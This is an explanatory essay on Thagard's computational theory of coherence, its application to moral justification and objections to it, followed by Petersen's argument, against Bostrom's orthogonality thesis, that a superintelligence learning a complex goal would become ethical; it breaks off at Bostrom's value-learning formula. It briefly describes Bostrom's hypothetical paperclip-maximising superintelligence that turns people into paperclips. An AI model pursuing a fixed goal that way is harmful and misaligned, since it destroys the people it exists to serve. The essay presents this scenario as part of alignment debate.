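# Coherence reasoning in ethics and the argument that a superintelligence would be ethical

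## What coherence means and how it can be computed

Coherence reasoning is a way of deciding what to believe or aim at by looking for the combination of beliefs and aims that fits together best. Philosophers have long used it to explain how people justify scientific theories and moral principles. It also bears on whether reasoning alone could lead a very intelligent machine to good goals. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) that it might. His argument draws on a computational theory of coherence that Paul Thagard, another philosopher, began to publish in the late 1980s.

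A final goal is something an agent seeks for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it seeks as a means to something else. If a student learns Italian only to read Dante, learning Italian is an instrumental goal. Reasoning can easily change that goal, since the student may find a good translation and stop learning Italian. It is much less clear that reasoning can change a final goal.

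The best-known reason for doubt is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any degree of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on one island. The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not about how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal or how having to learn a goal would affect the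 machine.

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, and that no belief is beyond revision. It is one response to a regress problem, since if one belief justifies another, something must justify the first belief too. Foundationalists instead stop the regress at basic beliefs that need no support from others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentism is a minority position about knowledge in general and is widely accepted only in moral philosophy. Its popularity there owes much to John Rawls and the idea of reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting moral principles and judgments about cases to each other until they fit.

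These descriptions of coherence all depend on the notion of "fit", which nobody defined exactly for most of the idea's history. Thagard tried to define it.

### Explanatory coherence

Thagard first developed his theory of coherence for science. Thagard (1989), *Explanatory coherence*, gives seven principles for judging how well a hypothesis fits the evidence and other hypotheses. A later version of the list appears in Thagard (1997), *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*. Coherence is symmetric in this theory, so if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. These ties weaken as the explanation uses more hypotheses, so the theory favors simpler explanations. Analogous explanations of analogous facts also cohere.

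Two propositions incohere if they contradict each other, or if they are rival explanations of the same fact and no explanatory link connects them. Thagard's example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which might be explained by a meteorite strike or by a fall in sea level. These hypotheses could both be true, but scientists treat them as competitors. Another principle makes a hypothesis less acceptable if it explains only a small part of the relevant evidence, as would an economic theory that explains the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no other downturn. The remaining principle, data priority, gives observation reports some acceptability of their own.

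A program called ECHO implements the theory. It takes a list of statements such as "hypotheses H1 and H2 together explain evidence E1", builds a network from them and computes which propositions to accept. Thagard applied it to Lavoisier's case for oxygen against phlogiston, to Darwin's case for evolution against creationism, and to legal disputes. Someone has to decide beforehand what explains what, and ECHO does not check those decisions, so the quality of its results depends on them.

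### The general problem

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, took the idea out of science and turned it into a general mathematical problem. (Karsten Verbeurgt is a computer scientist.) A coherence problem has these ingredients:

- a finite set E of elements, which may be propositions, goals, actions, images or other representations;
- a set C+ of positive constraints, each a pair of elements that fit together;
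- a set C− of negative constraints, each a pair of elements that resist fitting together;
- a weight w for every constraint, giving its strength.

A solution divides E into a set A of accepted elements and a set R of rejected ones. The division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. W is the total weight of the constraints the division satisfies, and the task is to find the division with the largest W. Often no division satisfies every constraint, so the solver treats them as desiderata and trades them off against each other.

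The meaning of acceptance depends on the subject. In the justification of beliefs, the elements are propositions, with positive constraints from explanation and entailment and negative constraints from inconsistency. In ethics, the elements are principles and particular judgments. In practical reasoning, they are actions and goals. An action has a positive constraint with a goal it helps to achieve and a negative constraint with an action that rules it out. Goals can therefore be accepted or rejected like any other element, which is the theory's most important feature where a machine's goals are concerned.

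An acknowledged limitation of the definition is that it cannot represent three propositions that are inconsistent together even though any two of them are compatible, because every constraint joins exactly two elements.

Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate the calculation with a four-element case. Two elements are rival diagnoses, measles (e1) and an allergy (e2), and the other two are the propositions that the patient has a fever (e3) and that the patient has a rash (e4). The rival diagnoses have a negative constraint between them. Measles explains both symptoms and the allergy explains only the rash, so positive constraints connect e1 with e3, e1 with e4, and e2 with e4. The sensible answer is to accept measles, fever and rash and to reject the allergy.

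Suppose every constraint has weight 1. Accepting e1, e3 and e4 satisfies the negative constraint and both of the constraints that tie measles to its symptoms. It violates the constraint between e2 and e4, because the rash is accepted and the allergy is rejected. So W = 3, out of a total weight of 4. No division can reach 4, because satisfying both constraints on e4 would put e1 and e2 on the same side, which violates the negative constraint. Six of the 16 possible divisions tie at 3.

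| Accepted elements | W, all weights 1 (of 4) | W, conflict weighs 2 (of 5) | W, conflict weighs 2 and evidence added (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1, e3, e4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| e2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| e1, e3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| e2, e4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| e1, e2, e3, e4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Some of the tied answers are absurd. Accepting only e2 means diagnosing an allergy in a patient with neither rash nor fever. This scores as well as the sensible answer because it accepts exactly the elements that the sensible answer rejects. Swapping the accepted and rejected elements never changes W, since it doesn't change which elements are on the same side as each other.

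Doubling the weight of the conflict between the diagnoses, as in the third column, removes two divisions from the tie, the one that accepts both diagnoses and the one that rejects both. Four still tie, in two mirror-image pairs. We can break these ties by adding a fifth element that stands for observation, since a doctor has taken the patient's temperature and looked at the skin. This element must always be accepted, and it has a positive constraint of weight 1 with e3 and another with e4. Accepting e1, e3 and e4 and rejecting e2 then scores 6 out of 7, and none of the other 15 divisions scores more than 5. Both changes are necessary, because if the conflict still had weight 1, accepting both diagnoses and both symptoms would tie for first place even with the fifth element.

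### Favoured starting points

A set of beliefs and its exact reversal are therefore equally coherent. In *Coherence*, a textbook chapter on the model, Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out that a person who flipped every belief at once would be exactly as coherent as before. That person would, for example, stop believing that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands and start believing that the Moon is made of cheese. Something other than coherence therefore has to favour some elements over others at the outset.

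Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish three kinds of coherence problem. A pure problem favours no elements, while a foundational one requires certain elements to be accepted. A discriminating problem favours certain elements but allows them to be rejected if they fit badly enough with the rest. In Blokpoel and van Rooij's formal version, a discriminating problem adds a bonus to W for each favoured element that is accepted, so a solver can still reject one when doing so satisfies enough other constraints to outweigh the bonus. Similarly, in the medical case, the solver must accept the evidence element but can still reject the reports of fever and rash, for example if a faulty thermometer would explain the reading better than any disease.

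Every version of the theory that Thagard had turned into a program was discriminating. Thagard defends data priority on the grounds that experience has shown observations to be very likely true, so people should believe them unless there is substantial reason not to. He grants that this support comes from background knowledge about how reliable observation is, not from explanation. A critic can reply that such knowledge is one more set of beliefs in need of justification, and that giving it special standing concedes something to foundationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherence theorists make a similar concession, and some of their theories may be better classed as weak forms of foundationalism. Whichever label is used, these theories rely on their starting points for justification that coherence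 cannot provide.

The older complaint against coherentism is that it argues in a circle, with A justifying B, B justifying C, and C justifying A. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that a program that maximises W evaluates all the elements together, so each verdict depends on the whole pattern of constraints. It does not follow a step-by-step chain of inferences, which would prove nothing if it returned to its start. This is a good answer to the charge that mutual support makes no sense as a procedure, because the procedure exists and gives definite results. It does not show that the results are true, and Thagard and Verbeurgt treat truth as a separate problem.

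Thagard and Verbeurgt take truth to be correspondence to a world independent of minds. They argue that such a world best explains why different people have similar experiences and why experiments so often fail to give the results scientists hope for. Observation involves causal contact with that world, and data priority lets this contact influence which hypotheses are accepted. That gives some reason to expect the accepted hypotheses to correspond to the world as well. *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (Thagard 2006) narrowed the claim. It rejects the view that coherence always leads to truth, and holds that explanatory coherence leads to at least approximate truth when explanation consists in describing mechanisms. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it is far less obvious what could play the part of observation for moral judgments.

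### Finding the best division

A person can check all 16 divisions of four elements by hand, but n elements have 2ⁿ divisions, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred propositions. Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore compare exhaustive search with four faster methods. The simplest takes the elements one at a time and puts each where it satisfies more weight. Its answer depends heavily on the order of the elements. In the medical case, the order in which the diagnoses come up can determine which one the method accepts. A greedy method starts from a random division and repeatedly moves the element that raises W the most, until no single move raises it further.

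Thagard's preferred method is a neural network, the one ECHO uses. Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become excitatory links with positive weights, and negative constraints become inhibitory links with negative weights. At each cycle the program computes the net input to unit j from all the units i linked to it, where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight of the link:

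netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ

The program then updates all the units at once. Each unit first loses a small fraction d of its activation aⱼ. If its net input netⱼ is positive, the program adds netⱼ(1 − aⱼ), which moves the unit towards 1; otherwise it adds netⱼ(aⱼ + 1), which moves the unit towards −1. The program repeats this cycle until the activations stop changing, and accepts the elements whose units finish above zero.

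In ECHO, a special evidence unit stays at activation 1. Activation spreads from it to the data, then to the hypotheses that explain them, and then to higher-level hypotheses. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for d. With these values, the activations in the medical case settle at about 0.51 for measles, −0.17 for the allergy, 0.55 for the fever and 0.52 for the rash. The allergy gains a little activation from the rash in the early cycles. Measles gains more because it receives activation from both symptoms, and it then inhibits the allergy until the allergy's activation falls below zero.

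Without an evidence unit, the starting values have to determine which set of elements is accepted and which is rejected. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest starting every unit at 0.01, and report that the network reaches the sensible answer in the four-element case. If the units had started at −0.01, the same equations would have swapped the accepted and rejected elements.

Such a network is not guaranteed to find the best division. It may never settle, or it may settle on a division that no small change improves even though a better one exists. In practice it has worked well. ECHO handled more than a dozen scientific and legal cases, some with over 150 propositions, in fewer than 200 cycles each, and larger networks took no longer than small ones. On the examples that Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, the network agreed with the greedy method except in how it broke ties. But the inventors chose and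 encoded all these examples themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on the interconnected beliefs of a whole mind.

The coherence problem is also NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every instance of it. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Such a method would also yield fast methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that those problems have no fast methods, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

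The proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many of the lines connecting them as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes an element and each line becomes a negative constraint, and there are no positive constraints. A line that runs between the groups is then a satisfied constraint, so the best cut is the most coherent division. MAX CUT is therefore a special case of the coherence problem, and since MAX CUT is NP-hard, the coherence problem is too.

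A solver can still aim for a division that is provably close to the best. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method for MAX CUT whose expected result is at least 0.878 times the optimum, up from an earlier guarantee of one half. The method first solves an easier problem in which each point is assigned an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. Each line is given a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its ends, so the score is higher when the arrows point further apart. A random plane through the origin then splits the arrows into two groups, and it separates the two arrows with probability θ/π. The guarantee is the smallest ratio of this probability to the score over all angles, which is about 0.878567, at an angle of roughly 134 degrees. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the method carries over to coherence problems with the same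 guarantee. For a positive constraint, the score is higher when the arrows are closer together and the plane must leave them in the same group, but the smallest ratio is the same.

Johan Håstad had proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard, which left open whether a guarantee between 0.878 and 0.941 was possible. In *Optimal Inapproximability Results for MAX-CUT and Other 2-Variable CSPs?*, Khot, Kindler and colleagues (2005) showed that beating 0.878567 for MAX CUT is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point of a network must be given one of a fixed set of labels, and each line has a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. The conjecture is that, with enough labels available, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some labelling obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles in which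 no labelling obeys more than 1%.

The conjecture has now been proved by AI, in a proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who noted that OpenAI also has direct proofs of the optimal hardness result for MAX CUT that do not rely on the conjecture. Because MAX CUT is a coherence problem, any better guarantee for coherence would also be one for MAX CUT, so the limit applies to coherence too. Favouring evidence does not make a better guarantee possible, because a solver can treat an always-accepted element as an ordinary one and, if it ends up rejected, swap the two sides, which leaves W unchanged.

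Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 88% of the greatest possible coherence, however intelligent the machine running it is. This limit applies to the worst case, and a good method may do far better on the problems that come up in practice.

A high score is also weak evidence that a solver has accepted the same elements as the best division. In the medical case, accepting the allergy and the rash scores 5, while the best division scores 6, but it differs from the best division on three of the four elements. Blokpoel and van Rooij state the general result that a division with nearly the greatest coherence can differ from the best one to any extent, and that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can be guaranteed to match the best division on all but a fixed number of elements. An agent that settles for the most coherent set of goals it can find in reasonable time may therefore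 end up with goals that fit together almost as well as the best set but have little in common with it.

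## Does coherence justify moral judgments?

Observations constrain a doctor's beliefs about a patient, but nothing obviously does the same for moral beliefs. Thagard (1998) nevertheless argued in *Ethical coherence* that coherence can justify both general moral principles and judgments about particular cases. On this account, a person has good reason to hold a moral judgment when it belongs to the most coherent set of principles, judgments, factual beliefs and goals.

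Thagard's case starts from two complaints against foundationalism, which Marcello Guarini quotes in a critical paper, *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning* (2003). The first is that nobody has found moral foundations that come close to winning general assent. The second is that the proposed foundations are rarely substantial enough to support much of a morality, so foundationalism leads to scepticism. A coherentist needs no agreed first principle and can use everything that people bring to a moral argument. In an argument about the death penalty, that usually includes rules, crime statistics, costs and comparisons with other cases. Thagard intends the theory to describe how people reason about morality at their best, and to provide a standard for criticising them when they reason badly.

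### Four kinds of moral coherence

Thagard distinguishes four kinds of coherence, each with its own elements and constraints.

| Kind | Elements | Source of positive constraints | Source of negative constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Principles and particular judgments | A principle entails a judgment | Inconsistency |
| Explanatory | Factual hypotheses, evidence, and the principles that depend on them | A hypothesis explains the evidence | Contradiction or rivalry between hypotheses |
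| Deliberative | Actions and goals | An action or goal helps to achieve another goal | Two actions or goals are hard or impossible to combine |
| Analogical | Hypotheses about which features of two cases correspond | Similarity of meaning, appearance or structure, and relevance to the purpose of the comparison | Rival ways of matching the same feature |

Explanatory coherence matters in ethics because many moral principles depend on facts. For example, defending capital punishment as a deterrent depends on whether it actually deters crime. Analogical coherence covers arguments such as Judith Thomson's about abortion. Thomson imagines kidnappers who hook a person up to a stranger to keep the stranger alive. She suggests that if it is wrong to force that person to stay connected, it is also wrong to force some women to continue a pregnancy. The same algorithm can solve all four kinds of coherence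 problem, so Thagard puts all the constraints in one network and solves them together.

Deliberative coherence, which Thagard developed with the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is the kind that applies to goals. Their program DECO favours what Thagard calls intrinsic goals, the final goals that people have for basic biological or social reasons. It favours them as ECHO favours observations, so it can still reject one. A goal's priority is the weight, between 0 and 1, of the constraint that links it to the element that is always accepted.

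Suppose a monk has comfort, fasting and solitude as final goals, each with priority 0.6. Comfort conflicts with the other two, and each conflict has weight 0.5. Accepting all three goals satisfies only the priorities and scores 1.8. Rejecting comfort loses 0.6 but satisfies both conflicts, for a score of 2.2, the highest of any division into accepted and rejected goals. The monk still has the bodily need that made comfort a final goal, but he no longer aims at it.

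Deliberative coherence can revise a final goal only if the agent has something else that can outweigh it, either other final goals or factual beliefs that bear on it. If only one goal has any priority, and nothing else in the network has support of its own, the best division always accepts that goal. Swapping the accepted and rejected actions and goals would improve any division that rejects it, because the swap would satisfy the goal's priority and leave the rest of the score unchanged.

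The choice of which goals to favour can also decide the outcome. In one of Millgram and Thagard's examples, a decision theorist has a job offer from Harvard. DECO recommends moving when his final goals are scientific understanding, his own happiness and his family's. It recommends staying when his own comfort and his family's are also final goals. DECO evaluates only the goals that someone has entered and has no method for coming up with new ones.

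### Should Paul Bernardo be executed?

Thagard's main example concerns Paul Bernardo, a Canadian who sexually tortured and murdered two young women. Canada has no death penalty, so he received a life sentence. Some people who had long opposed the death penalty felt that he deserved to die, and this judgment did not cohere with their other views.

The network represents the mind of someone in that position. A negative constraint connects "Bernardo should be executed" and "Bernardo should not be executed." The principle that killing a defenceless victim is wrong supports the claim that capital punishment is wrong, which in turn supports sparing Bernardo. These constraints are deductive, although the deductions need further premises, such as that executing Bernardo would be a case of capital punishment. On the other side, the principle that preventing serious crime is good, together with the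 hypothesis that capital punishment deters it, supports the claim that capital punishment is sometimes justified, which supports executing him. The deterrence hypothesis competes with its denial, and both are connected to evidence, so this part of the dispute is explanatory. Executions would also serve the goal of keeping prison expenses low, which is a deliberative constraint. An opponent of capital punishment might add an analogical constraint by comparing an execution with other killings of helpless people.

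Most of these constraints cannot settle whether Bernardo should be executed. In a simplified version of the network, the claims form two opposed sets. One contains the claims that capital punishment deters, that it is sometimes justified and that Bernardo should be executed, and the other contains their denials. Accepting either set in full and rejecting the other satisfies every constraint within and between them. The verdict therefore depends on the constraints that link these sets to commitments the person keeps either way. If the evidence on deterrence is evenly balanced, sparing Bernardo is most coherent when the principle against killing the defenceless has more weight than crime prevention and prison costs combined, and executing him is most coherent when it has less.

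In this version of the network, the belief about deterrence follows the moral verdict. Someone who accepts the execution gains coherence by also accepting that executions deter, and someone who rejects it gains coherence by denying this, even though both have seen the same balanced evidence. This happens because constraints are symmetric, so a factual claim that supports a moral conclusion is also supported by it. Somewhat stronger evidence on the other side would not change either person's belief if the link between deterrence and the moral conclusion outweighed the difference in evidence.

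Real disputes look much like this. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe a conflict over the death penalty in Nebraska in which each side believed it had both the moral high ground and the evidence. They suggest that a desire for moral coherence can lead people to deny that a moral question involves any trade-off. This is some evidence that the theory describes moral thinking correctly, and Harman (2011) finds evidence that people reason towards reflective equilibrium by satisfying many constraints in parallel. But if the theory is accurate, moral thinking includes a form of wishful thinking, so showing that people reason this way does not show that they should. Millgram and Thagard recognised the danger of letting goals determine factual beliefs, and left open how deliberative coherence should influence explanatory coherence. Thagard could settle the factual questions first and hold those answers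 fixed while solving the moral ones, but he would then have to give up solving for all four kinds of constraint at once.

### Who sets the weights?

Since the verdict on Bernardo depends on the weights, the theory needs a way to set them. Scientists can test a choice of weights against history, because they largely agree about which theories deserved acceptance. ECHO produced the accepted verdict in its historical cases using the same settings for all of them. Guarini doubts that ethics has a comparable set of agreed verdicts, and argues that agreement about past cases would not be enough anyway.

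Suppose two people both give weight 5 to the principle against killing the defenceless and weight 3 to preventing crime, but one gives weight 1 to saving public money and the other gives it weight 3. They agree about every past dispute in which the principle conflicted with only one of these aims, because 5 is greater than 3 or 1. When the principle conflicts with both aims, the first person upholds it, by 5 to 4, and the second abandons it, by 6 to 5. Their past agreement doesn't show which of them has the right weights.

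The same difficulty affects the balance between the four kinds of coherence. A strict Kantian may give no weight to empirical considerations, while a strict utilitarian may consider only those. The philosopher R. M. Hare would probably have given little or no weight to analogies, since they often depend on intuitions that he thought moral theorists had no right to assume. Thagard replies that the extreme versions of Kantian and utilitarian ethics conflict with most people's moral judgments, and that real moral arguments mix both sorts of concern. He admits, "I do not have an algorithm for establishing the weights on people's constraints", but hopes that discussion will produce a common set of constraints from which coherence algorithms can produce consensus.

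Guarini answers that this shows at most that both sorts of concern deserve some weight. He is right, and this matters because the Bernardo case depends on how much weight each gets. Thagard criticises foundationalists for not getting general agreement on their starting points, but his own theory needs similar agreement on its weights.

Language models can already help set up a network. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) generated sets of propositions to match coherence networks whose structure they knew, then asked language models to reconstruct the networks from the text. OpenAI's small reasoning models of the time reconstructed sparse networks perfectly in about half of cases. The experiment did not test whether models can decide how much a moral conflict should count, which is a different task from working out which statements support or contradict each other.

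### Counting one reason several times

Guarini's next objection concerns what counts as a single element. Suppose Jack broke a promise, and doing so did not maximise happiness. The principle that an action is right only if it maximises happiness then implies that Jack acted wrongly. This principle also entails narrower ones, such as that breaking a promise is right only if it maximises happiness, which leads to the same verdict. In Thagard's theory, the narrower principle adds another positive constraint and so makes the verdict more coherent, although it adds no new reason.

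(Guarini also derives a principle about keeping promises, which does not in fact apply to Jack, who broke one. The objection works equally well with the principle that anything Jack does is right only if it maximises happiness.)

This could change a verdict. Suppose a firm intuition that Jack acted rightly has weight 2, and each principle's link to the opposite verdict has weight 1. The intuition outweighs the general principle by 2 to 1. With the two narrower versions added, the principles outweigh the intuition by 3 to 2, as long as the solver keeps all of them. Thagard's preference for simpler explanations doesn't prevent this, because it penalises derivations with many premises, and each of these has only two.

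A defender might say that most moral principles have unstated exceptions, so the deductions are never valid. Guarini replies that if people can spell out the exceptions, he can restate the argument with them included. If they cannot, moral reasoning contains no real deductions, and Thagard has to drop deductive coherence. The second reply is weaker. In Thagard's theory, a solver can violate a constraint with a penalty, which suits principles with exceptions rather well. He could replace entailment with a looser kind of support and keep most of the theory.

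The literature on reflective equilibrium has a better repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Norman Daniels requires background theories to support moral principles for reasons at least partly independent of the judgments those principles already match. If someone's only reason for believing that nobody is responsible for their choices is that it would help show that nobody should be very badly off, the belief adds no support to that conclusion. A similar rule would give no extra weight to principles derived from one another. But a network of weighted pairs doesn't record why anyone holds an element, so whoever builds the network would have to use their own judgment to apply the rule.

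### Arguing from coherence

The objection Guarini considers most important is that people have no access to global coherence when they argue. To persuade someone that one set of beliefs is better because it is more coherent, a person needs grounds for thinking it is more coherent, and nobody can work this out in their head for a large set. Even the Bernardo network, with nine propositions besides the evidence, has 512 possible divisions. Guarini rejects the suggestion that people could use a computer, because Thagard wants to capture what good reasoners have always done, and they managed without one. He also thinks it is not enough for a network in the brain to settle on the most coherent set, because a person who cannot give grounds for a view cannot use it to correct anyone else.

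A reply can draw on Harman, who separates the internal reasoning by which people change their minds from the reasoning they do with others. He holds that internal reasoning tends to be unconscious even when its results are conscious, so a person could reason well without being able to state a coherence score. People can also argue about coherence one constraint at a time, by pointing out an overlooked inconsistency or an ignored comparison. Most moral argument proceeds this way, and it can show that a view has a drawback but not that the view is worse overall, which is what Guarini asks for. The objection has less force against a machine that stores its beliefs as an explicit network, because the machine could report the scores of any two sets of beliefs, even if it could not be sure it had found the best set.

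Millgram raised a related problem in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000), which Thagard describes as whether the approximate coherence that available algorithms achieve leads to truth. This is a serious worry because a nearly optimal set of beliefs can differ from the best one on almost everything. Thagard responded in *Coherence: The Price Is Right* (2012). According to his earlier work on scientific truth, a highly coherent theory can be presumed approximately true if it also explains more evidence over time and scientists find the underlying mechanisms that explain why it works. The germ theory of disease met both conditions, as microbiologists and then molecular biologists worked out how microbes cause illness. Phlogiston theory was false even though it was highly coherent for most of the eighteenth century.

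Thagard claims this link to truth for natural science and hopes that it may extend to social science, but he gives no moral example. Researchers might well discover the mechanisms that lead people to believe that cruelty is wrong, but it is unclear how explaining the belief could show that it is true. A defender of ethical coherence can reply that moral judgments do not need to correspond to independent facts and that coherence justifies them in some other way, but this makes it harder to say what is wrong with a coherent set of terrible values.

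### Many coherent moralities

The oldest objection to coherentism is that several incompatible systems may be equally coherent. Thagard himself observes that Osama bin Laden's theological and political beliefs were highly coherent for him and his followers. He adds that when people reach coherent but mistaken conclusions in everyday life, they have often left out evidence and alternatives. This answer is reasonable when the error is factual, but it applies less obviously when people agree about the facts and value different things.

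Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that the method does not start from arbitrary beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives initially credible commitments a presumption in their favour, so a neat but invented system cannot compete on equal terms. In its wide form, the method also requires people to test their judgments against rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from other fields. A system that seems coherent only because its holder has ignored the objections would fail this test. In Thagard's terms, considered judgments are favoured elements that a solver can still reject, and the wider testing adds elements and constraints to the network.

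This answer removes many rivals, but people's considered judgments can differ too. Rawls also proposes leaving out judgments that a person holds with little confidence, but this might remove the ones that could have led the person to a better view. The encyclopedia's example is someone with far-right commitments who feels a slight pull towards equality and liberty.

The alternative is to let people revise their starting points freely. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends a radical version of the method, in which a person may undergo something like a moral conversion, for example after reading Marx or Nietzsche. This makes it easier to escape bad starting points, but also easier to abandon good ones, and it weakens the presumption that was supposed to exclude invented systems. Holding starting points more firmly would rule out more systems, but would make the result depend on where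 each person began.

Rules for resolving conflicts do not remove this difficulty. Fanselow proposes that when a principle conflicts with an intuition, a person should keep whichever contributes more to the coherence of their beliefs as a whole. This rule gives more guidance than a demand for consistency, which requires a revision but does not determine which one. But two people with different beliefs can both follow the rule correctly and resolve the same conflict differently, with one keeping the principle and the other keeping the intuition.

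A stricter notion of coherence would rule out more moral systems, but it might beg the question. Marino (2013), in *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism*, argues that the usual methods demand principles that are as few and as simple as possible, which biases them against the view that there are several basic moral principles. She defends a minimal conception based on consistency instead. Utilitarians may welcome the demand for simplicity, but they would need an independent argument that morality is simple.

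Thagard has himself criticised reflective equilibrium because it can settle on stable but suboptimal norms, according to Wikipedia's *Reflective equilibrium*. He recommends identifying the appropriate goals of a practice and adopting the norms that best achieve them. This can improve norms that already fit together when people broadly agree about the goals, as they do for medical research or criminal trials. But much moral disagreement is about which goals are appropriate, and *Ethical coherence* includes goals among the elements that coherence is supposed to evaluate.

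## Petersen's argument from learning goals to ethics

If coherence can lead a person to revise a final goal, it might do the same for a machine. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that coherence might even make the machine ethical. His chapter, published the following year in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, is a reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom describes an AI that designs better versions of itself until one of them is a superintelligence, with abilities as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's. If its final goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, it would turn people into paperclips along with everything else, even though it bore them no malice.

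Petersen plays devil's advocate and tries to rely on principles that Bostrom already accepts. His argument has seven premises:

1. Any fairly complex goal leaves many details open, so programmers cannot specify it fully in advance.
2. A superintelligence with such a goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is to look for coherence among beliefs and possible versions of the goal.
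4. A coherent agent acts consistently with its future final goals.
5. For software, this consistency extends to copies and descendants as well as future selves.
6. It also extends backwards to predecessors, including the human designers, and through them to everyone else.
7. Looking for coherence among everyone's goals is ethical reasoning.

Petersen concludes that a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal will become ethical by learning it. He draws premises 1 to 5 from Bostrom, though Bostrom does not word all of them this way, and premise 3 depends on how Petersen interprets one of Bostrom's proposals. Petersen adds premises 6 and 7 himself.

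### Why a machine would have to learn its goal

Even the goal "maximize paperclips" leaves much unspecified. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips too flimsy to hold anything, or clips in a simulated world. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but not all of them. Showing the machine a sample clip and telling it to make more like that would not help much, because it would still need to know which similarities matter. Human goals are harder to specify. A programming language has no basic term for happiness, and philosophers cannot agree on how to define it in other abstract words.

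It is an open question whether an object counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because all the paper and all the people are being turned into paperclips. This matters especially for the rest of the argument, since a machine that maximises paperclips is much less dangerous if paperclips have to be useful.

The machine can learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. Learning a final goal seems impossible, for a reason Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed by some further standard, and that standard was the real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning.

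Yet people seem to learn new final goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, he appears to have changed what he cares about most, and for the better. Someone could object that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better means to it. But as Aristotle observed, we learn little from calling happiness the chief good until someone explains more clearly what happiness is, and working that out seems as much like choosing a final goal as like finding a means to one.

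Specificationism, which Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins developed, builds on this observation. It holds that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more concrete. Petersen proposes that an agent can do this by looking for overall coherence. He thinks coherence is substantive enough to guide the agent's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself, so relying on it would avoid both sides of Hume's dilemma.

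A goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to revise it. Beliefs also limit goals, since a machine cannot coherently aim to make clips from a substance it believes does not exist. Goals influence beliefs too, because if stronger and lighter materials might allow more clips, the machine has a reason to study materials science.

This is a good answer when a goal is vague, but it does not show that a machine could give up its goal. Every way of specifying "maximize paperclips" still has the machine making paperclips. The monk could stop aiming at comfort because he had other final goals that outweighed it, whereas the paperclip machine has only one final goal. People's interests can influence the machine only by affecting what its goal turns out to mean, and Petersen's later premises are supposed to explain how this happens.

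Petersen names Thagard's theory as an inspiration but leans towards a different account of coherence, the minimum description length principle. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald explains that the principle treats learning as compression, because any regularity in data can be used to shorten their description. The best hypothesis H for data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data when described with its help. Petersen does not work out how to apply this to goals. The principle might not remove the problem of setting weights, since Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the choice of code needs its own justification.

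### Bostrom's value learner

In his book, Bostrom favours a design for learning complex goals that he calls AI-VL, which he adapted from a proposal by Daniel Dewey. It uses utility functions, which give every possible world a score. Since programmers cannot write the right utility function for a complex goal, the AI considers many candidates and averages them according to how likely each is to be right. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, writes this as:

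Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

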